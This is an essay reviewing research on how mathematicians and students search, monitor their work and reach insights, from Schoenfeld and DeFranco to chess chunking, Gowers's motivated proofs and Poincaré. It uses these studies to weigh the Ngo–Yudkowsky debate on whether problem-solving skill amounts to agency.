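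Some players set subgoals. Given 1, 2, 5 and 8, for example, a player might aim for 3 × 8 and then make the 3 by subtracting 2 from 5. Players voiced a subgoal in only 9% of the usable recordings, and 58% of players never voiced one. They solved 65% of the problems on which they voiced one subgoal, 53% of those on which they voiced none and 47% of those on which they voiced several. The researchers suspected that several subgoals were a sign of trouble, since a player whose first one works doesn't need another. A language model turned the transcripts into diagrams of each player's search, and the pattern was weaker or not significant when two less accurate models made the diagrams.

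Most of the time, these players seem to have tried operations on the numbers they had and looked at the results. That can still be goal-directed search, which only requires people to keep or drop steps according to whether they help. But the study can't show whether the players were searching, because Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that they were and coded everything as moves in a search. Their scheme had no category for a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." The players were also members of the public working on arithmetic for at most three minutes, so their habits may be weak evidence of how mathematicians work.

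### Schoenfeld's time-lines

Schoenfeld recorded high school students, college students and mathematicians working on harder problems. He divided each session into periods of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, and plotted them on a timeline. Researchers have since applied these categories to the written working of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work at length before they answer.

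In one typical session, two students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the full 20 minutes, despite clear signs that it wasn't working. When they were asked at the end how the approach would have helped them solve the problem, they couldn't say. Schoenfeld had more than a hundred recordings of students working on unfamiliar problems, and in roughly 60% of the attempts they stuck to one quick decision. The students had a goal, but they had stopped using it to judge what they were doing, so their persistence contributed to their failure.

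A mathematician's time-line looked very different. He was given a difficult two-part problem and spent more than half his time trying to make sense of it. He also kept commenting on his progress. At one point he said he didn't know where to start, and analysed the problem for another two minutes. Later he noticed that a single technique would complete the solution, and he applied it. He came up with many ideas that could have wasted his time, but dropped those that weren't helping. He solved the problem and most of the students did not, although he could readily recall fewer of the necessary facts and procedures than most of them could.

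Schoenfeld then tried to teach this behaviour in a college course. Students spent about a third of class time solving problems in small groups, and he went round asking what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help them. At first they had no answers. Because he kept asking, they began to discuss their answers to his questions before he arrived, and by the end of the term this had become a habit.

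After the course, students stuck to one quick decision in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems. One pair started from an unfounded assumption, noticed it after a few minutes and tried something else. The new approach led to eight and a half minutes of complicated computation before one of them said they were getting nowhere and should start again. They soon found a solution. Schoenfeld thought success on unfamiliar problems depended heavily on luck and prior knowledge, and that good control had given the pair the chance to succeed. The course also taught heuristics and gave students months of practice, so control may not account for all the improvement.

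### Eminent and less eminent mathematicians

Schoenfeld's mathematician might have been unusual. According to Selden and Selden, Thomas DeFranco looked for the same behaviour in eight other people with doctorates in mathematics, but many of them neither solved his problems nor showed the control he expected. At Schoenfeld's suggestion, he repeated the study with two groups of eight men. The men in one group had national or international reputations and had published 836 articles in total, and some had been presidents or vice-presidents of the main American mathematical societies. The other group had published 132 articles and had no such honours. In this second study, which he published in 1996, DeFranco recorded all 16 men working on the same four problems with no time limit. The eminent group succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, and the other group in 7.

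One problem was to prove that if side a of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two sides, b and c, then the opposite angle A is smaller than the average of the other two angles. The angles add up to 180°, so it is enough to show that A is less than 60°. The law of cosines gives a² = b² + c² − 2bc cos A. If A were 60° or more, cos A would be at most 1/2, so a² would be at least b² + c² − bc. That equals ((b+c)/2)² + 3(b−c)²/4, so a would be at least (b+c)/2, which contradicts the assumption.

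Some mathematicians in both groups couldn't recall a fact they needed for a particular method, such as the law of cosines, but this held back only the less eminent group. A solver who forgets such a fact can usually find another method. For example, the law of sines can be used here instead. It says that the sides are proportional to the sines of their opposite angles, so the assumption becomes 2 sin A < sin B + sin C. The right-hand side equals 2 cos(A/2) cos((B−C)/2), which is at most 2 cos(A/2). Since sin A = 2 sin(A/2) cos(A/2), it follows that sin(A/2) is less than 1/2 and A is less than 60°.

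DeFranco judged that the eminent mathematicians made good control decisions in 22 of their 32 attempts. In these they sometimes wandered, but in ways that led to a solution. He found that in 17 of the other group's attempts, the solvers avoided the long, futile pursuits typical of students but did not make good use of what they knew. He concluded that both groups were experts in mathematics, but that only the eminent mathematicians were experts in problem solving.

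The gap in results is too large to be due to chance, but control may not fully explain it. Mathematicians with six times as many publications may also know more, work faster or be more confident. It is also hard to judge a decision fairly when the same recording shows whether it worked. And going by the figures, at least seven of the eminent group's 29 solutions must have come without the good control that DeFranco saw in the rest.

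When a problem is unfamiliar, classifying it correctly at the start may matter less to success than one might expect, even for mathematicians. McGivney-Burelle (1999), in *The nature of control in the problem-solving process*, gave mathematicians at research institutions four problems. Two shared a deep structure, meaning the same underlying mathematics, and two were alike only on the surface. In about half of the recordings, the mathematicians misidentified the deep structure. Identifying it correctly was not significantly linked to solving the problem or to efficient control, though a modest link could have gone undetected. None of the mathematicians noticed that two of the problems had the same structure.

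### A cycle of conjecture and test

Marilyn Carlson and Irene Bloom tried to describe the whole process in 2005, after observing eight research mathematicians and four doctoral candidates on four problems. Savic (2015) summarises their framework in *On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving*. Solvers first orient themselves, for instance by drawing a diagram or naming the unknowns. They then plan, execute the plan and check the result, usually repeating these three phases several times. Planning contains a smaller cycle, in which they conjecture that an approach might work, imagine carrying it out and evaluate what they imagine.

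One of the problems used a square sheet of paper with an area of three square inches, white on the front and black on the back. The solver folds one corner towards the opposite corner until the visible surface is half white and half black, and must find how far the folded corner is from the fold. They might first imagine folding the corner to the centre. The black flap would then be an eighth of the sheet and the visible white three quarters, so the corner has to go further. Folding it all the way to the opposite corner leaves only black visible, which is too far. The answer must lie in between, and the solver can now look for an equation. If the distance is h, the flap has area h² and the visible white has area 3 − 2h². These are equal when h is 1, so the corner is one inch from the fold.

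Although neither imagined fold was a serious attempt at the answer, both were useful because the solver could compare their results with the goal. That comparison makes the inner cycle a clear example of goal-directed search. The cycle is also close to Yudkowsky's description, in which a mind considers a possible input, works out its result and scores it.

Carlson and Bloom thought the mathematicians' good decisions came from well-connected knowledge and managing their emotions. The mathematicians were curious and confident at the start but later became anxious and frustrated, and frustration sometimes overwhelmed them while they were checking. Selden and Selden report that experts and novices have similar emotional reactions to problems, but experts handle them better. Selden and Selden also describe an account by Valerie DeBellis and Gerald Goldin in which a solver who starts out curious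 may respond to frustration by revising their strategy, while one who starts out bewildered may look for safe procedures. When those fail, frustration can lead to anxiety and to relying on an authority or avoiding the problem.

This complicates Ngo's suggestion that people without their emotions and reward signals would not be much worse at pattern recognition. He may be right about that, but if frustration is one way people notice that an approach is failing, someone who no longer felt it might lose some control over the solving process as well as some drive. Recordings of healthy mathematicians can't separate these two effects.

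### Does the cycle hold for proofs?

Carlson and Bloom's solvers worked in an interview room on problems that had answers. Research mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, which take longer, and they usually work unobserved. Savic gave nine mathematicians and five graduate students notes containing theorems to prove, along with pens that recorded their writing and speech, and let them work whenever they liked. He then compared how a topologist and one of the graduate students worked on a theorem that had given many of the other participants trouble.

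The theorem is about semigroups, which are sets with an associative operation, written here as multiplication. A semigroup is commutative if ab = ba for all its elements a and b. An ideal is a non-empty subset that contains every product of one of its elements with any element of the semigroup. The theorem states that a commutative semigroup S whose only ideal is S itself is a group. A group is a semigroup with an identity, which leaves every element unchanged when multiplied by it, and an inverse for each element, which multiplies with that element to give the identity.

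To prove it, take any element s and multiply it by everything in S. The products form an ideal, so they make up all of S. In particular, they include s, so se = s for some e. Any element t can be written as su, so te = sue = seu = su = t, and e is the identity. Since e is a product of s with something, s has an inverse.

The topologist wrote out the theorem, thought about it for a minute and took a break of about an hour, during which he went for a walk. When he came back, he wrote that multiplying an element by all of S gives S, and began to deduce from this that the element had an inverse. After 32 seconds of silence he crossed everything out and noted that he first needed an identity. He already had the key fact, but was using it to look for an inverse when he could have used it to find the identity first. After another break of an hour and a half, he wrote that he suspected the theorem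 was false and asked himself why an identity should have to exist. He then looked for a counterexample. He spent three hours and 17 minutes on the theorem, including breaks. The graduate student spent 41 minutes and never questioned whether the theorem was true. He mostly made small corrections and kept to one idea, supposing that there was no identity and looking for a contradiction.

Savic found that the cycle described most of what both of them did. But the topologist once had to go back and look up a definition in the middle of his planning, and the student sometimes went on without checking. Some of the student's pauses also seemed to combine checking with planning. Savic suggested replacing the cycle with overlapping phases. The cycle also fit well partly because of his coding rules. He hadn't been in the room, so he counted every break as planning, and a pause as checking if a correction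 came straight after it. Rules like these can label a walk or a silence as a phase of the cycle without anyone knowing what the mathematician was thinking.

Savic counted 22 instances of monitoring by the topologist and 13 by the student. But the topologist talked a great deal and the student did not speak, so there was more to count for the topologist. Monitoring made up about 24% of everything Savic coded in this way for the topologist and about 41% for the student. As Savic thought, it is better to compare what they monitored. The student mostly corrected his notation and wording, while the topologist asked whether the theorem should be true at all.

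### How far is control separate from knowledge?

These studies show fairly clearly that knowing the relevant mathematics isn't enough, because control can fail even when the solver has the knowledge. Schoenfeld's students had more of the facts readily available than the mathematician who beat them, and DeFranco's less eminent group had doctorates.

There is much less evidence that good control can exist without knowledge. Schoenfeld's mathematician may have been rusty on the facts, but he had years of mathematical experience. Carlson and Bloom found that solvers' monitoring went wrong when they lacked conceptual knowledge, presumably because they couldn't tell which signs of progress to trust. Lester, Joe Garofalo and Diana Kroll taught monitoring to two classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds for 16 hours over 12 weeks. They concluded that control develops alongside understanding of the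 mathematics, and that teaching control works best within a particular subject.

But something like control also appears well outside mathematics. In Annette Karmiloff-Smith's experiment, children built a closed loop from cardboard pieces of railway track. Four- and five-year-olds mostly joined the pieces in whatever order they picked them up, while eight- and nine-year-olds sorted the straight pieces from the curved ones and planned the loop. Schoenfeld also thought monitoring looked much the same in reading, writing and mathematics. People may have a general habit of checking their progress but still need to learn what counts as progress in each subject.

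### Is monitoring one's work a form of agency?

Ngo contrasted mathematics with the job of a chief executive and listed metacognition among the things the executive needs more. The recordings are evidence against that claim. Control is a form of metacognition, and people who lack it do badly on unfamiliar problems even when they know the mathematics. But this doesn't mean that mathematicians need the other things an executive needs.

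Control works like goal-directed search, except that the solver keeps or drops whole approaches instead of single steps. Neither requires a goal outside the problem. Schoenfeld notes that AI researchers in the 1970s also found that more complex programs needed executive control. For example, Earl Sacerdoti's planning program NOAH was designed to avoid steps that would block later ones, such as painting a ladder before using it to paint the ceiling. It had this limited form of control without choosing its own tasks.

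The closest link to agency is self-starting. By the end of Schoenfeld's course, students were questioning their own work without waiting for him to do it. They had not begun the problem unprompted, though, and one can imagine someone who checks their work carefully once another person has set them going but never starts anything themselves. The topologist showed a little choice of aims when he doubted the theorem and turned from proving it to trying to refute it, but both aims served a question that Savic had given him. Nobody in the recordings showed reach, and the tasks gave them no reason to act on anything beyond the page.

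Persistence is harder to judge because most of the sessions were short. In Schoenfeld's surveys, more than 200 high school students thought, on average, that about 12 minutes was a reasonable time to spend on a problem before deciding it was impossible, which suggests that school mathematics demands little persistence. Savic's participants showed more. The topologist returned to the theorem twice in one morning unprompted, and the graduate student worked through the notes over nearly four days. But they had volunteered for a study, and someone had already checked that the theorems could be proved.

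## Do experts search less as they know more?

Researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems for the mathematicians in those recordings. On familiar problems, experts often don't seem to search at all. Someone who already knows the trick with reversed polynomials writes down the proof at once. If most expertise is like that, Ngo was right to describe mathematics as largely pattern recognition, and people search mainly while they are still learning.

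### Chess positions and river steamers

The best-known evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud about a position, and found that grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players without looking much further ahead. They were also far better at remembering positions they had only glimpsed. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage vanished. (Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.)

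Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters see a position as a handful of familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. The usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks is a rough extrapolation. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that remembered positions using a small store of patterns, and calculated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match a master.

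People recognise types of mathematics problem in a similar way. Dan Hinsley, John Hayes and Simon found in 1977 that students sorted algebra word problems into about 18 kinds, and often knew the kind after a few words. On hearing "a river steamer", one student predicted a problem about travelling upstream and downstream, and already had an idea of which times or distances to compare. When a problem mixed features of two types, some people treated it as a triangle problem and others as one about speed and distance, and this affected which details they picked out as important.

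In physics, Jill Larkin and her colleagues found that experts and novices used much the same equations in opposite orders. Suppose the problem is to find how long a bullet spends in a barrel half a metre long if it accelerates evenly from rest and leaves at 400 metres per second. A novice uses means-ends analysis, starting from the unknown time, recalling that it equals distance divided by average speed, and making the missing average speed a subgoal. An expert first works out that the average speed is 200 metres per second, then divides 0.5 by 200 to get 0.0025 seconds. In an early study that compared one expert with one novice, the expert took less than a quarter of the novice's time.

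The expert seems to reach the answer without looking at the goal, but these were exercises from an introductory course, where nearly everything a solver can calculate is useful. Working forward is much riskier when there are hundreds of possible deductions and most are useless.

### Practice without a goal

Novices may work backwards because they lack the patterns, and John Sweller found that working backwards could make those patterns harder to learn. In an early experiment, he asked students to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 16 to 28, for example, one can go through 48, 19 and 57. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two moves. The students solved the problems easily, but very few noticed the rule.

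They didn't need to notice it, because a student who multiplies whenever the number is below the target and subtracts whenever it is above will get from 16 to 28 without a mistake while paying attention only to the gap between the current number and the target. Sweller and Marvin Levine also found that people who knew where a maze's exit was learned less about the maze's structure than people who didn't.

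Sweller, Mawer and Ward then tried removing the goal from problems in mechanics and geometry. Some students got ordinary questions, such as how far a car had travelled. Others got the same situations but were asked to calculate as many quantities as they could. When the students later worked on ordinary questions, those who had practised without a specific goal were more likely to work forward, as experts do. Researchers call this the goal-free effect.

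Sweller's explanation was that means-ends analysis fills working memory. The novice with the bullet has to keep in mind the time they want, the equation that gives it, the missing speed, and the equation for that speed. A longer problem adds more subgoals. A student who calculates whatever they can needs only the values they have and one equation that fits them, which leaves attention for noticing which steps go with which situations.

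The effect is real but limited. Sweller and his co-workers recommend goal-free practice only where there are few things to calculate, because students otherwise wander. The explanation is also disputed. In 1996 Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak had people control a simulated tank of sea creatures by adjusting conditions such as temperature and salt. Those who explored without a target learned more about how the tank worked and did better when later given a new target. The researchers attributed this to strategy, saying that people without a target ran experiments to find the rules, while people with one kept trying to bring the tank closer to it. On that account, the explorers also had a goal, which was to understand the tank.

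The best way to solve a current problem may not be the best way to build expertise, so mathematicians may not get good at proofs just by relentlessly pursuing them.

### Looking further ahead with practice

De Groot's finding that stronger players don't look much further ahead has not held up well. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled chess players search more and deeper. But chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from someone's moves how far ahead they looked, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row, and the game still has about 12 quadrillion positions.

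Van Opheusden and colleagues modelled each player as a searcher who scores a position by the patterns of pieces in it, explores the most promising continuations, drops weak ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. By fitting this model to a person's moves, they estimated how many moves ahead the person was planning. Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by 90 points on the scale used in chess, so they would be expected to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 46 of the 90 points to overlooking fewer patterns and 36 to deeper planning. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. Among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, players also came to plan further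 ahead and overlook fewer patterns. Their judgement of patterns improved too, but it had started out worse than that of the thirty.

The model assumes search, so it can't show by itself that people search. But versions without a search tree predicted players' moves less well, and the squares ten players looked at resembled those the model's search visited. Estimated depth also rose when players had 20 seconds for a move instead of five, although they didn't play any better. The estimates of four to six moves are probably too high, because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Estimated depth still increased with practice when van Opheusden and colleagues changed that assumption.

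Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the study to the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or from looking ahead. The results suggest that the two work together. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that mattered in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues think that better recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. However, these players had played around a hundred games, and the benefit of looking further could level off long before someone becomes a master.

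Another reason to expect mathematicians to keep searching as they gain expertise is that they move on to harder problems. Schoenfeld's mathematician and DeFranco's eminent group still had to look for an approach, though their knowledge presumably made them better at telling a promising one from a poor one.

### A program that could not backtrack

Mathematicians have far more possible steps to choose from than board game players, yet they rarely seem to try them blindly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, and Mohan Ganesalingam wanted to know how mathematicians avoid this. One example in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) is an exercise about a subset S of a group that contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y. The task is to show that S contains the inverse of each of its elements.

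A theorem prover from the 1970s was trying to show that a set S containing b also contains b⁻¹, given that S contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y. It looked for x and y in S such that xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹, and tried b for both because b was the only element it had. That would have required bb⁻¹ to equal b⁻¹, so the program tested the equation on a small group, found it false and backtracked. A person is more likely to notice that, with only b available, there is just one way to use the hypothesis, which is to put bb⁻¹, the identity e, into S. Taking x = e and y = b then gives b⁻¹. Ganesalingam and Gowers drew a general rule from this: a solver should apply a fact that looks essential and can be applied in only one way, even without seeing how it will help. Someone who follows this rule takes the step without first checking that it brings the goal nearer.

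Ganesalingam and Gowers thought that people approach harder proofs by looking for an intermediate statement that follows from the assumptions and implies the conclusion. A person guesses one, finds that it doesn't help, works out why, and uses the reason to make a better guess. This is still search, but each failure narrows the remaining options. Ganesalingam and Gowers did not claim to understand fully how people keep this search under control, so they restricted their program to problems that a good mathematician would normally solve without backtracking, and did not allow it to backtrack at all.

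The program keeps a list of known statements and a list of targets. It ranks the kinds of move in a fixed order and at every step makes the highest-ranked move available. Tidying up comes near the top, followed by reasoning forward from what is known and then reasoning backward from the target. Using a placeholder for an unknown object and working out later what the object must be comes near the bottom. Ganesalingam and Gowers based the ranking on their own reactions to many problems and on the principle that safe moves, those likely to belong to the final proof, should come first.

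One of its problems concerns a metric space, which is a set with distances between its points. The space X is complete, meaning that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of X. The program has to prove that a closed subset A is complete too. It expands the definition of completeness in the target and takes such a sequence in A. Because X is complete, the sequence has a limit, and because A is closed, the limit is in A. The program matches this with the target and stops, having taken no wrong steps.

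Gowers posted the program's proofs on his blog beside proofs by an undergraduate and a doctoral student, without revealing that a program had written any of them. No commenter suspected it. When he later told readers and asked them to pick out the program's proofs, roughly half of the voters on each problem chose correctly. The write-ups could therefore pass as human, but this doesn't show that people solve problems the way the program does, even though the write-ups followed the program's steps in order.

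One of the program's failures is at least as informative. When asked to show that the elements common to two subgroups H and K form a subgroup, it has to prove that a product xy lies in both. Nothing stops it from deducing that x⁻¹ is in H, which is true but useless for that step. Ganesalingam and Gowers say a person wouldn't bother, because "we are not interested in" x⁻¹. So even on a routine exercise, people who work forward seem to choose their deductions with the goal in mind. This is some evidence that Larkin's physicists were still using the goal, only less visibly.

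### Proofs without rabbits

Gowers has since tried to extend this account to proofs that contain real ideas. He calls a proof motivated if it shows where its ideas come from. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he aims to find a finite set of kinds of move that would generate every such proof. If he succeeded, it would show that much of what looks like inspiration consists of ordinary steps that mathematicians leave out when they write up their proofs.

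Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, objected that the human method of finding proofs may be too complicated for anyone to write down as rules. Playing Go well already seems to require a method like that, and he expected proofs to be more complex than Go. If he is right, mathematicians can describe only a small part of what guides their moves, and they rely mostly on recognition.

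So far the project has not settled the matter. In September 2025, Gowers announced a plan in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* to collect about 1,000 motivated proofs within two years. Contributors would use an interface that doesn't let them type formulas. They would have to build each object from what is already on the screen or accept an obvious suggestion, which would force them to show how someone could have thought of it. By the end of March 2026 the group had a working prototype, which Gowers described as "very preliminary" in *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026).

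The case for the database rested partly on a forecast about language models. Gowers thought that they had learned to guess and check because published proofs hide the failed attempts, and that they would probably plateau below research level. They did not plateau there. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), though he doubted that the models were yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. Engineers did not have to describe the human method, whatever it is, before building models that could produce these results.

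Gowers's group has also proposed a measure of a proof's difficulty, which he describes in his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) as roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. A 10-bit hint is one of about a thousand possibilities, so a patient expert could in principle try them all. A 40-bit hint is one of about a trillion, which is too many to try. On this measure, learning more mathematics shortens the hints someone needs for a given theorem, and so shortens the search. They may not search less over a career, though, because they can then attempt theorems that used to be out of reach.

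### The cat that catches mice

Even if some experts find their answers by recognition alone, an argument Yudkowsky made about cats would still apply. In the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked which part of a cat does the consequentialist thinking. Yudkowsky said that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, bits of its brain may change, and the cat later looks up the changed patterns. No single lookup has to involve a search, but all of them point towards catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. Someone who inspected every neuron for consequentialism and found none would therefore be wrong to conclude that the cat had none. Yudkowsky said that the same applies to people, but that people also search more explicitly, which is part of why they, unlike cats, have spaceships.

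This is a convincing explanation of why recognition is useful. Chess masters learned their patterns over thousands of games that they were trying to win, and they would not have kept a pattern that suggested losing moves. So when an expert does not visibly search, that is weak evidence that past results did not shape what the expert does.

If the reply is right, patterns shaped by past success should also work in conditions like the old ones and mislead people when the conditions change. Abraham Luchins tested something close to this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 by filling the largest, pouring off 21 and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. Most used the long method again, although 23 − 3 is enough. Then he asked for 25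 from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The long method gives 42, and many people who had practised it failed to find 28 − 3, which was easy for people who had not practised the method.

Their habit had come from success and was now leading them away from the goal. An aim inherited from training and an aim someone is pursuing now both produce the right answer while conditions stay the same, but only a person who compares the result with the present target will drop a method that has stopped working. Psychologists use the same idea to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing. After moderate training the rat presses less, but after very long training it tends to keep pressing. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues tried five times to produce this effect in people and failed each time, so human skills may stay more responsive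 to present aims than the rat experiments suggest.

Probably no evidence about people could count against the weak form of Yudkowsky's reply, which is that useful patterns owe their usefulness to some past selection by results. If experts search, that supports him, and if they don't, he can say the selection happened during their training. Goal-free practice comes closest to an exception, since students learned useful patterns without a target to reach. Yudkowsky could answer that a teacher had chosen problems in which most calculations were worth learning. That would save the claim, but the aim would then be the teacher's, and the skill would be poor evidence that the student is an agent.

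A stronger version would be that patterns shaped by success also give people the ability to pursue the same goal in new circumstances. Luchins's results count against that, at least for habits formed over a few minutes. Yudkowsky's wider worry needs something like the stronger version, because it is about abilities that spread from mathematics to the rest of the world. A general method of search could spread that way, but knowing fifty thousand arrangements of chess pieces is of little use outside chess, and it hardly helped masters recall even chess pieces placed at random.

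## Where do sudden insights come from?

A chess master can recognise a position because they have seen others like it. Mathematicians also report sudden ideas about problems that nobody has solved, so they can't be recognising an earlier solution. Psychologists call such an idea an insight, especially when it follows an impasse, a period when the solver is stuck. If insights arrive without the solver searching for them, Yudkowsky's description may fit some of the most creative work in mathematics poorly.

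### Poincaré's omnibus

The most famous report of a sudden insight is by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who told a meeting of psychologists in 1908 how he had discovered Fuchsian functions almost thirty years earlier. Just as the sine function keeps the same value when its input increases by 2π, a Fuchsian function keeps the same value when its input z changes to (az + b)/(cz + d) for certain sets of numbers a, b, c and d.

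Poincaré spent two weeks trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that some of these functions did exist. He then deliberately looked for a formula for them, guided by an analogy with functions he already knew, and found one without difficulty. After that he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the idea when he got home. Later, after failing to make progress on some questions in arithmetic, he went to the seaside, where he realised while walking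 on the bluff that these questions led to the same geometry.

Poincaré insisted that sudden insights came to him only after days of conscious work that seemed to have achieved nothing. He compared ideas to atoms with hooks, which normally hang motionless on a wall. He thought conscious effort sets some of them moving, and they go on colliding after the person stops thinking about the problem. The collisions are not completely random, because the effort releases only ideas that might be relevant. Most of the combinations are useless and never reach awareness. He thought those that do appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty.

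The mathematician Hadamard defended nearly all of this in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). The results of a mathematical journal's earlier questionnaire disappointed him, because most of the replies came from people whose names were by then unknown and because nobody had asked about failures. He relied more on letters from colleagues and on his own experience. Once, when a noise woke him abruptly, he found he had the solution to a problem he had long been working on, and it lay in a different direction from anything he had tried.

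Hadamard borrowed terms from Graham Wallas, whose 1926 book *The Art of Thought* divided creative work into four stages. A person works on the problem consciously (preparation) and then leaves it alone (incubation). The idea arrives (illumination), and the person checks it (verification). The omnibus story fits these stages well.

The story has weaknesses as evidence. Poincaré told it decades later, and people are more likely to remember sudden ideas that worked. He also couldn't observe the unconscious work, only infer it. Hadamard considered two other explanations, that a break rests the mind or that it lets a person forget a wrong approach. He accepted them for some discoveries but not for this one, because a rested or open mind would still have to do some new work, and Poincaré was chatting and had less than a second. That makes a long spell of fresh thinking on the step of the omnibus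 unlikely, but Poincaré could have had a few stray thoughts about the functions earlier in the journey and easily forgotten them by 1908.

### Choosing by beauty

Hadamard quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that it takes two to invent anything, one to make combinations and the other to choose among them. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of search, in which a mind generates possibilities and scores their results. But Yudkowsky's solver scores each step by how much closer it gets to proving the theorem, while in Poincaré's account the unconscious selects elegant ideas, which may not help. Poincaré admitted that some of his sudden ideas failed when he checked them, and said that almost all of these would have been beautiful if they had been true.

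Yudkowsky could answer, as he did about the cat that catches mice, that a mathematician's taste may have formed through years of seeing which ideas worked, so that beauty has become a fairly good guide to usefulness. This is plausible, but nobody has observed the combinations that the unconscious is supposed to reject, so it remains a conjecture that the unconscious selects among them.

Wallas doubted that an aesthetic instinct alone could drive a mathematician's thinking. Hadamard replied that Wallas was confusing the drive, which determines what a person works on, with the mechanism that finds the answer. Hadamard thought beauty mattered to both, but only the drive is part of broader agency. Someone might have an excellent sense of which ideas fit a problem but no inclination to choose a problem to work on.

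### Can people feel a solution coming?

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked students to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line from cold to hot. Some problems were school algebra, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9, and others were classic insight puzzles. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and students had to work out when they cover half of it (day 59). In another, students had to work out how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others, which is possible if one stands on a hill.

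Thirty-nine students gave usable ratings. In the last minute before a correct answer, their warmth ratings rose gradually on the algebra problems but hardly at all on the insight puzzles, where they jumped when the answer came. The students had also ranked the problems in advance by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with their results for algebra, but for insight puzzles the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, a gradual rise in warmth was more typical of wrong answers than of right ones.

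These results suggest that people solving insight puzzles can't consciously steer by how close they are to the goal, as means-ends analysis requires. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because someone factoring an expression knows the procedure and can tell how much of it is left, whereas the puzzles have no procedure. In later work on magic tricks, warmth did not differ between the solutions that people called insights and the rest.

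People may also make progress that they can't feel. In *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*, Durso, Rea and Dayton used a riddle about a man who asks a bartender for a glass of water. The bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The answer is that he had hiccups. People rated how closely pairs of words from the story were related, and the researchers used the ratings to draw networks of the words, which differed between those who had solved the riddle and those who hadn't. Other people gave ratings repeatedly as they worked, and they began to rate the words that mattered for the answer as more closely related before they solved the riddle.

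### Insight as search

On one account, insight is ordinary goal-directed search through different ways of representing the problem. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon argued for this in 1990 using a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Their subjects had to work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, could cover the remaining 62 squares. Most people start by trying arrangements, but there are far too many to check. One subject, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. No arrangement can work, because every domino covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

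Kaplan and Simon thought that solvers reach the insight by looking for something that stays the same across their failures. Whenever someone places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are the same colour. To test this, they varied how easy it was to notice the two kinds of square. Some people got a blank grid, and others got one with "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. The second group solved the problem faster and needed fewer hints. On this account, failed attempts give solvers the information they need for the insight, as Poincaré's fortnight of failed attempts may have done for him.

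James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle's progress-monitoring theory explains when people start to look for a new approach. They applied it to the nine-dot problem, in which people try to draw four straight lines through all the dots of a three-by-three square without lifting the pen. The solution needs lines that extend beyond the square. According to the theory, people draw each line through as many new dots as they can, and look for a different approach only when they see that they are falling behind. The first three lines can easily cross three, two and two new dots, so people don't see that they are falling behind until the last line.

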